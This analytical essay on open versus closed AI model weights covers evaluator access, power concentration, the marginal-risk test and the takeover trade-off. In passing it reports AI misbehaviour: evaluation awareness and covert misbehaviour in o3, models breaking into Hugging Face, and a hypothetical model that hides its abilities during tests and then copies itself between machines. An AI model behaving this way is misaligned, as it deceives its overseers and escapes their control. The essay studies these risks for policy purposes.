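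Some safety problems are also easier to find in larger models. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this ability grows with size across families of open-weight models. Someone who studied only 8-billion-parameter models might therefore conclude that the problem is minor.

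A stronger version of the commenter's objection is that researchers usually already have the previous model when a developer decides whether to publish a new one. A team that had Kimi K3 could probably have done most of its experiments without Kimi K3.1 Pro. The research argument therefore supports having some strong open-weight models, but not necessarily publishing each new one. Withholding models would hinder research more over time, however. If every developer stopped publishing at a fixed threshold, outsiders would still be studying the same models years later, while closed models became steadily less like them.

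### White-box access without publication

White-box access could give researchers much of what they want while the developer keeps the weights. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), full white-box access lets evaluators see a model's activations and fine-tune it with their own training objective. This access carries a security risk because someone who sees enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it, perhaps even the weights. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

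In 2023, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* found that lack of access often limited research and recommended a special research interface. In a 2024 open letter, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, signatories asked companies for legal and technical protection for people who test their models in good faith.

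Companies were slow to respond. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared the deep access that seven developers gave safety researchers. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of their best models. For Anthropic, the indicator listed employee-level access for one outsider, Greenblatt. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described most outside evaluations as black-box, meaning evaluators could only send inputs and read outputs.

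Evaluation awareness has made that harder to defend. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI. They edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a reverse experiment, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers can't edit a model's reasoning through an ordinary interface.

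When Anthropic read the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs 6.5% of the time that the model recognised a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned this only 0.8% of the time. Outsiders can't check such figures without similar access. Apollo Research therefore wants external evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's own staff, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

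In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had started work, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

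In one respect this kind of access is better than having the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they were at a much earlier stage of development than the final versions outsiders usually test. Someone who downloads a model also gets only a version the developer chose to publish, so open weights would not have revealed the problem in time either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally and what it permits them to do, neither of which can be learned from the weights.

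| | Ordinary interface | Published weights | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing internals | No, or very little | Yes | If the company agrees |
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | No | Yes | If the company agrees |
| Seeing unreleased versions and internal use | No | No | If the company agrees |
| Who can take part | Any customer | Anyone with enough hardware | A few chosen organisations |
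| Can the company end it? | Yes | No | Yes, unless a contract or law prevents it |

Researchers can't yet rely on embedded access, because companies promised it voluntarily and only recently. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, set out conditions for the new arrangements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in generous terms, but the warning is reasonable.

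Even good terms would not replace everything published weights make possible. Embedded evaluators are there to check a company's claims about its own models. OpenAI is unlikely to give a place to a doctoral student who needs two years and several failed attempts to test an odd idea about how models represent honesty. Greenblatt thinks better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. That seems right for checking the newest models, provided someone other than the company controls the terms. It seems much less true of exploratory research, which benefits from many people trying things that nobody approved.

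### How closed weights could concentrate power

The second argument, that openness disperses power, would hold even if every safety researcher had perfect access to models. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of withholding some weights, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports her view that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. She may not have changed her mind, since she and her colleagues also wanted to preserve the benefits of openness where that was safe.

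Closed weights could lead to catastrophe by making society dependent on a few companies. If the strongest models run only on the servers of three companies, and hospitals, banks and ministries reorganise their work around them, those companies, or a government with power over them, can change the terms or cut someone off. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after Fable 5's launch, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI worries that decisions about who may use such models are quietly moving out of open politics. The technology companies' July letter in favour of open weights, which Willison quotes, calls closed models "single points of failure".

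Dependence on closed models also makes surveillance easier. Requests pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can read them and a government may be able to demand them. People tell these models about their health, their legal troubles and their politics. A government could also use the strongest models to read more intercepted messages than any secret police force could hire people to read.

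The last step is a seizure of power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop a takeover if enough of them refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work, a small group controlling those systems would need far fewer willing people. The group might be an AI company's leadership, or a head of government who had taken charge of the AI companies. Greenblatt lists an AI-enabled coup among the large risks that wider public awareness of AI could help reduce. Such a regime might be very hard to remove, so people who fear it consider it a catastrophe comparable to losing control of AI.

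### Which of these steps open weights would block

Open weights are most useful for reducing dependence on whoever controls access to a model, because nobody can remotely disable a downloaded copy. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.AI released its GLM-5.2 model one day after the American restrictions on Anthropic's models.

But the owner of that copy needs chips to run it. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, about the total memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, leaving none for the computation itself. A university or a chain of hospitals could buy that many chips. A household or a small charity would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could also cut off their access, though they could usually switch to another.

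The shortage is worse in poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China had about 15%. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks open weights are one of the few ways for countries without such chips to build their own AI capacity, because those countries can adapt smaller models that run on ordinary servers.

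Gomes also cites a fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024. But training is still concentrated in a few places, so countries that don't train their own models would depend on others to publish new ones. At the moment, most of those publishers are Chinese companies, which could stop releasing their models.

A dissident who runs an open-weight model on her own machine leaves no record with a company, which helps her avoid surveillance. In December 2026, the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* called open weights the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That seems too strong, because the secret police can download the same model and run many more copies of it, and a government too poor to train its own surveillance system would get one free.

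Open-weight models do least to prevent a seizure of power. A company or government that planned one would keep its best model private, and open releases by others would not take it away. Its opponents might have an open model nearly as good, but if the recent lag in capability holds, that model would be about two months behind the best public closed model and further behind any private one. Whether two months matters depends on how fast someone could turn a lead into control.

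Even when everyone has the same model, whoever can run more copies can do more with it. If a government could run a million copies and its opponents 2,000, the government would get 500 times as much work done, including work on the next model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia gains when training and use are spread among many customers, none of them strong enough to develop its own chips. Publishing weights could therefore disperse power over models without dispersing power over chips.

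With open weights, courts, journalists and rival agencies could still use a capable model to spot propaganda or an intrusion into their systems. The public would also know roughly what the strongest AI can do, which would make it harder for a small group to surprise everyone. Both would hinder a coup, though they would probably slow a well-prepared group more than stop it.

### Spreading power by other means

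In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Asawa and Gonzalez agree with both sides about the danger but think their remedies are wrong. They think broad restrictions would leave a few unelected people in charge of a very powerful technology, and that open weights wouldn't solve this. An open model weak enough to be safe would not counterbalance the leading companies, while one strong enough to do so would be dangerous. They argue that governments would not accept the stronger model, given that the United States had already restricted Mythos-class models that had safeguards.

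That prediction has not held so far. Open-weight models have since come much closer to the frontier, and by mid-October the US government had not banned them. The prediction could still come true, because a government may tolerate a model that is two months behind the frontier until somebody uses one in a serious attack.

Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions with enough money, chips and talent to work at the frontier. These institutions would train researchers and advise governments. Companies would securely share knowledge and white-box access with the institutions, but would not decide alone which researchers got access or when to revoke it. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to drug approval, which doesn't rely on the manufacturer's word alone, and to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works.

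The proposal addresses the shortage of chips and expertise, which publishing weights does not, but it is vague about who would run the institutions. Asawa and Gonzalez want government, industry and philanthropists to fund them permanently. If the fear is that government or companies will hold too much power, it is doubtful that institutions dependent on their funding could limit that power.

Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls on chips instead. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored use, leaving regulators able to see less than before. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools.

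This evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that restricting open weights would make misuse more common, because a smuggled chip and an office worker's forbidden chatbot are very different from a model that can help with a pathogen. A restriction could lead some people to use models in secret and still reduce the number who can do serious harm.

### Whether openness would provoke harsher control

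The most serious reply to the argument about power comes from Mowshowitz, who argues that publishing dangerous models could lead to more state control than withholding them. To keep a dangerous model closed, a government has to supervise a few developers, but once copies are on thousands of private machines, it has to supervise the machines or their owners.

If a small group used a downloaded model to start an epidemic that killed 50,000 people, the government would be unable to recall the model, and voters would want to know how it would prevent the next attack. It could register everyone who owns powerful chips, inspect data centres and require chips to report what they are running. It would have little time to design safeguards against abuse, and emergency powers often outlast the emergency. People who supported open weights because they distrusted the state would then face a state with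 more power than it would have needed to regulate a dozen developers.

Gomes, a supporter of openness, has already proposed a mild form of this control. He suggests chips that can prove what software they are running, with limits on unverified computing. He also wants protection for civil liberties and an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Still, whoever controlled the verification would have power over everyone who runs a large model, the kind of power that open weights are supposed to disperse.

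The June order gives the reply some support, because the American government acted within days over what RUSI calls a perceived security flaw, without waiting for an attack. But the order also supports the other side. It took effect so quickly and completely only because the models were closed, and a government that can easily control three companies may use that control for purposes other than safety.

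Supporters of openness can also answer that withholding models avoids intrusive control only if nearly every capable developer does it. If American companies keep their models closed and a foreign company publishes an equivalent, the American government still has to decide whether to police downloads. And a state with exclusive use of the strongest AI could build a surveillance system even without terrorism as a pretext.

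Another drawback of dispersing power is that hostile governments can gain it along with citizens and small companies. The thread *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source and credits it with much of the progress in interpretability, but treats terrorists as a less central worry than a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Open weights would narrow the gap between North Korea and the United States as well as the gap between the public and the leading AI companies.

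No attack like the one imagined here has happened, so the reply's claim about how governments would respond remains a prediction. The reply is most convincing for models that could help a few people cause mass death, because a single misuse would be enough to change politics. It is weak for models well below that level, which can already let a hospital or a newspaper avoid depending on a single supplier.

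The difficult cases are models strong enough to act as a check on a government or a leading company. Such a model wouldn't need to know much virology, so a developer could leave virology out of the training data without losing much of the model's political value. Hacking is harder to leave out because the skills that would help a newspaper defend its systems overlap heavily with those an attacker needs.

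## The marginal-risk test and what it can show

The danger of publishing a model's weights depends on what people can already do without them. Early research on open weights often left out this comparison. Researchers might show that a model could accurately describe a dangerous virus, but not check whether Wikipedia described it just as well.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed a standard six-step method for estimating marginal risk. Both lead authors worked at universities, but some of their co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models.

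### The six steps applied to a pandemic virus

The steps come from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to a 2023 paper by Gopal and others about whether published weights could help people make a pandemic virus.

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly. Their attackers were individuals with no relevant training.
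2. Estimate the risk without open models. They did not examine how such a person might attempt bioterrorism by other means.
3. Describe the defences that already exist. They mentioned some obstacles, such as how few researchers can assemble an influenza virus, but not the controls on buying raw materials or DNA-making machines.
4. Work out what open models add, given those defences. They did not compare the model with the internet, or with a closed model whose safeguards a user had got around.
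5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. They suggested legal liability and insurance, without evidence that either would work against a well-resourced attacker.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. They did not discuss whether fine-tuning could already get a model to explain how to cause a new kind of pandemic, which would raise the marginal risk, or how much the internet already helps, which would lower it.

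Because of these gaps, the paper could not show by itself that open weights increase the danger, but its warning may still be true, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Six of the seven misuse papers they scored had such gaps. One of the six, Seger and colleagues' 2023 case for withholding weights, gave no evidence that open models had contributed to malware attacks. Only a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step.

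Phishing is an easier case. A language model can write thousands of personalised scam emails, but the harm depends on how many more people fall for them, and spam filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. Analysts also have crime records to start from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the past frequency of an attack, adjusted with case studies and expert judgement, to estimate the risk without AI, and then works out how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models phishing and other attacks in this way. There is no comparable record of novices deliberately starting pandemics, so the test is least precise for the disasters that most worry safety researchers.

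Kapoor and colleagues found that marginal risk varied with the type of misuse. Open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce fake sexual images of real people, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but that was in early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since.

### Why the baseline matters

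Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

The marginal-risk test should measure added risk as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The meaning of "without the release" is less obvious. Suppose the chance of an amateur causing a deadly epidemic in the next year will be 20 in 10,000 if a developer publishes a strong new model. The figures in this table are invented.

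| What people have without the release | Risk without it (per 10,000) | Marginal risk (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, but no AI models | 5 | 15 |
| Web search and existing open models | 16 | 4 |
| The same, plus the new model as a closed service with good safeguards | 17 | 3 |
| The same, plus the new model as a closed service with poor safeguards | 19 | 1 |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from 1 to 15 depending on what it is compared with. The comparison with web search gives 15, which is the risk added by all these models combined, and 11 of that came from models that were already out. A developer deciding whether to release this model would reasonably look at the remaining 4, because withholding it would not remove the others. A government deciding how much AI risk to accept should care more about the 15.

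The comparisons with a closed service concern how to release the model, since people could use it either way. If the service's safeguards are poor, keeping the weights private prevents little harm. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users can sometimes remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it through the company's own service.

Researchers and companies disagree on a baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of uplift in weapons and hacking typically compare a model with internet searches. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers' safety policies inconsistent about whether the baseline should include AI models already available.

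It is also hard to tell how much an existing model reduces the marginal risk of a new one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that a company can safely relax its safeguards once a rival has released an equally capable but less protected model. For misuse, the claim holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

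If a new open-weight model matched an existing one on every test but was a tenth of the size, its marginal risk could still be substantial, because many more people could run it.

Some developers might also want to count models that rivals are about to publish. How soon rivals would catch up is a factual question, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a danger in relying on the answer, which is that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

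### How the US government used the test in 2024

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department gave the job to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, published on 30 July 2024, used marginal risk as its main tool.

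Most organisations that sent comments to NTIA liked the marginal-risk test. Meta and Microsoft asked for it, as might be expected, but so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing pandemics.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open weights made it greater than it would be with a closed model of the same kind.
- It was greater than the risk from weaker AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
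- It came from future open models, over and above those already published.

NTIA admitted that risks meeting all three were hard to assess with the evidence it had. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. FedScoop reported that this could include compulsory audits and, eventually, limits on access to some models.

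The agency warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model had been released. That is a serious weakness in a policy of waiting for evidence, because nobody can recall the weights.

The Biden administration left office six months later. By mid-October 2026, the Trump administration had kept to half of NTIA's advice by not banning open-weight models. But its voluntary testing framework initially left out American ones, so it would produce little of the evidence that NTIA wanted.

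Kapoor and Bommasani later joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their co-author Arvind Narayanan was one of the report's senior advisers. The report describes marginal risk as one possible approach, calls it complex in practice, and states the main objection to it. The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of each contributor.

### Small increases that compound

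Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that total risk can grow substantially over a series of releases even if the increase from each one looks acceptable.

Suppose a government permits any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Developers then publish ten models, each raising the risk by 5% from where the previous one left it. All ten pass, but the total risk is now 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start. A yearly chance of disaster that began at 10 in 10,000 would have risen to about 16 in 10,000.

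If the government had compared every model with the risk before the first release, it would have stopped the second model, because two increases of 5% come to 10.25%. Under a rule that compares each model only with the previous one, ten releases can together raise the risk by 63%, even though the government would stop a single model that raised it by that much.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, makes this complaint and argues for dropping the concept. It adds that risk grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the risk rises by about 10% that month, even though no company has done anything that looks reckless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that when developers keep shifting the baseline, the absolute risk they create together may increase undetected.

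The essay also compares AI developers to laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. If a badly run laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the fact that another is just as careless does not excuse it. This is true, but the marginal-risk test would not excuse it either. Two such laboratories have a combined monthly chance of 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The test discounts only risk that duplicates existing risk. For example, a terrorist who already has one capable model may gain little from a second.

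### The first open model past a threshold

The developer of the first open model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus could not argue that earlier open models already posed the same risk. That release would account for nearly all of the added risk, even if ten similar ones followed.

A reader's reply to the essay gives an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the first to build it has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%, so each additional developer adds less risk than the one before. These numbers are made up and don't concern published weights, but open releases of a dangerous ability would probably follow the same pattern.

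Williams and colleagues see similar reasoning in biosecurity. When several laboratories already study a virus, one more may add fairly little risk, but work on a new pathogen brings a new danger that people are more likely to find unacceptable.

The first open developer could still say that closed models already have the ability. Tse and colleagues give this comparison some weight. They want the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that only match them, and lighter checks for models well below them.

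This seems too lenient for a model that is the first to make a dangerous ability openly available. The best closed models may have had the ability for months, but behind filters and monitoring that kept most attackers from using it. The open model then lets attackers do much more, even though it doesn't advance what AI can do. Tse and colleagues say elsewhere that an open model adds little if it copies abilities that are already "cheap and accessible". That is the better standard, because an ability behind a working filter is not accessible.

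Once somebody publishes such a model, everyone else can use it as their baseline. Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible company could set the standard for the whole industry in this way.

The test works best when a dangerous ability appears suddenly, because one release then has a large marginal risk that testers might notice. If abilities improve a little with each model, it may be impossible to say which one first crossed the threshold, and the compounding problem is worst.

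### How supporters of the test reply

Supporters say the same test should apply to closed models. Companies that sell access to them also excuse risks by pointing to competitors. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to rivals' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy allowed something similar if OpenAI stayed more protective than that developer and publicly acknowledged the change.

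Small increases in risk from closed models can therefore add up too, and a government that worried about this only for open-weight models would be treating them unfairly. But the total risk is easier to bring back down if the models are closed, because their developers can still tighten the safeguards.

Better defences could also bring the total risk down. In the illustration above, if they cut the risk by 5% after each release, the total after ten releases would be slightly lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their test for this reason, and note that open models can help to build them. This reply is stronger for hacking than for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

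Another reply is that analysts could fix the baseline at a particular date, rather than move it after every release, and limit the total increase in risk since then. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues, who accept the compounding objection, want developers to periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

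A fixed baseline solves the arithmetic problem but creates others. Somebody has to track the total and enforce the limit, and no company can do that for its competitors. Once the total reached the limit, the next developer would have to withhold even a model that added almost no risk, because of risks that others had created. The public would lose that model's benefits and be hardly any safer. Regulators would probably need both figures, the total to decide when to act and the marginal risk to decide which releases are worth stopping.

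### Whether the test favours openness

The marginal-risk test is a method that people on both sides already use. Databricks, a software company, told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish even frontier weights. Someone who wants to withhold dangerous weights can use the same test to show that the first open model with expert skill in virology would add a great deal of risk.

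Kapoor and colleagues write that the marginal-risk test is not a complete basis for deciding about a release, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits or to consider the harm of not publishing. It also can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

When the evidence is weak, as it usually is for catastrophic misuse, people's positions on openness affect what they recommend. Kapoor and colleagues advise governments to consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk. That rule favours publishing when the evidence is uncertain. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks before publishing, and Tse and colleagues lean towards caution in doubtful cases. The two groups could accept the same six steps, get the same inconclusive result, and still disagree about what to do.

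Who should bear the burden of proof seems to depend on how much harm a model could plausibly do. When the worst plausible outcome is more spam, it makes sense to ask for evidence of harm before restricting the model, since society can correct the mistake later. For a model that might help a novice cause a pandemic, the developer should have to show before release that the marginal risk is small.

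The test helps least with loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left AI takeover out of their analysis, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no ordinary baseline because the danger did not exist before AI. One risky model is also less likely to make the risk from another redundant. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double that chance, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

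## Why some who fear AI takeover would not fight open weights

Some people who fear an AI takeover think campaigning against open-weight models would be a mistake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in June 2025 that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill many people on average, but might save more by making takeover less likely. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued in August 2026 that small disasters will lead governments to restrict open weights anyway, so people worried about takeover should save their influence for something else. Mowshowitz shares their fear but opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models.

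### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and it was mainly worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies had similar models or soon would, and asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of one.

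He estimated that such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if all models this capable stayed closed and had good safeguards. In most years such models would kill few people or none, but occasionally a pandemic would kill tens of millions.

Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid at about 30 million and thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, which is less than his total of 100,000. To reach that total, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. A rise of 0.2 points and an average of 50 million deaths would also give 100,000.

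Greenblatt's reasoning allows for the larger figure because a few pandemics could be far worse than Covid, and one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. But the 100,000 is more a judgement than a calculation, and he called it quite uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists rarely use even the more destructive methods they already have.

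At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt estimated that to make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model closed. He doubted that it would, so he would consider the release harmful if AI posed no larger danger.

### How small a benefit would be enough

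Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%. He thought open weights could reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and by showing the public and governments what AI can do.

The reduction would not have to be large. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.00125 percentage points would save 100,000 lives in expectation. If takeover always killed everyone, that would mean lowering the chance of takeover from Greenblatt's 30% to 29.99875%.

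He didn't assume that it would. He estimated that takeover and other causes would kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, in expectation. Open weights would have to lower that toll by one part in 16,000 to offset a year of deaths from bioterrorism. Those deaths would continue for as long as the models stayed dangerous, because nobody can recall released models. To offset five years of deaths at the same rate, open weights would have to lower the 20% estimate by only 0.00625 percentage points.

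Because the break-even point is so low, the number of deaths from bioterrorism hardly affects the conclusion, which depends mainly on whether open weights make takeover more or less likely. A fall of only 0.0125 percentage points in the chance of takeover would offset even a million deaths a year.

Suppose open weights change the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody knows in which direction. A fall would save 8 million lives in expectation, 80 times the 100,000 yearly deaths, and a rise would add 8 million expected deaths to that toll. Someone who was 51% confident of a fall would expect a gain of 160,000 lives, enough to outweigh the 100,000 deaths and justify the release. At 50%, the expected gain would be zero and the deaths would weigh against release. Release is justified only above about 50.6% confidence, and nobody can estimate the effect of open weights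 on takeover that precisely.

### Whether open weights make takeover less likely

Greenblatt said he would not fully justify his view that the effect is beneficial, because it depends on difficult estimates of the value of extra safety research and public awareness. How heavily safety research relies on open weights is disputed. Greenblatt also mentioned, more speculatively, that free models could slow AI development by cutting the largest companies' profits and so discouraging investment.

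He acknowledged that open weights also have an opposite effect, because they help researchers outside the leading companies build more capable AI. His commenters added others. One feared that a model with bad aims could hide its abilities during the developer's tests, get published, and then copy itself from machine to machine. Another said North Korea probably couldn't train a frontier model from scratch, but might fine-tune one for dangerous purposes. The same commenter said Covid seemed to have made societies more reactive and worse at reasoning, so a wave of bioterrorism might damage people's judgement at a critical time.

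The public-awareness argument for open weights has probably weakened since 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) called a November report by METR the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. METR got its evidence from Anthropic's internal data, and no open-weight model could have supplied it. But outsiders can learn this way only if companies give them access. The direction of the effect Greenblatt argues for is plausible, but the evidence is much too weak to settle such a close question.

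### What Greenblatt would have people do

Greenblatt did not endorse publishing such models. He called it paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and said he would not campaign for it. But he thought people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against it either, because the release is probably beneficial from their point of view and fighting the many supporters of open weights would hurt them politically.

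He used "campaigning" to mean activities such as lobbying, organising a company's staff or writing opinion articles. He did not object to people predicting what would happen, or simply saying that they found a release unacceptably dangerous.

He did want pressure on companies to keep their promises. If a company said it would not publish a model above some danger level and then published one anyway, he thought critics should say that it broke its policy, but not that the release did more harm than good, because by his estimate it probably didn't. A company could weaken its policy if it argued for the change publicly and was honest about the deaths that might follow, though he thought this unlikely.

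He also wanted companies that publish such models to remove dangerous virology from the training data. He guessed this might cut the risk to a half or a third, which on his figures would leave 33,000 to 50,000 deaths a year. Checking synthetic DNA orders and the customers placing them could remove most of the risk until AI can help with advanced weapons research.

### Where his view reverses

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could either speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or replicate and adapt autonomously. A model with the second ability could copy itself to new machines, obtain the resources to keep running and adjust to obstacles without human help. At either point, publishing the weights could make loss of control more likely.

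He was less sure about a third point, when AI can greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. He also opposed releases that would reveal important training methods competitors didn't already know.

Closed models have very probably passed the first point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

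METR's figure is for overall progress, which comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, while Greenblatt's 1.5 is for algorithms alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, because two-thirds of 2.5 plus one-third is 2. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

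Even if AI caused only half of the extra speed, algorithms would be improving 1.75 times as fast because of it. At the bottom of METR's range, the figure would be 1.45 at most, just under Greenblatt's threshold.

This happened quickly. In April, Redwood Research guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff work as if they were 1.55 times faster. Because experiments also need chips, its formula raises that number to the power 0.55, which means algorithmic progress is about 1.27 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

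Nobody appears to have measured how much an open-weight model speeds up AI research. *Kimi K3*, an article from July, put open models' lag behind closed ones at perhaps three to five months, and by November Raschka's index showed 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag can be longer for particular skills. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. These estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use, while METR's finding includes the effect of stronger models that Anthropic has not released. A reasonable guess is that open-weight models will be able to do in the first half of 2027 what Anthropic's internal models did in the autumn of 2026.

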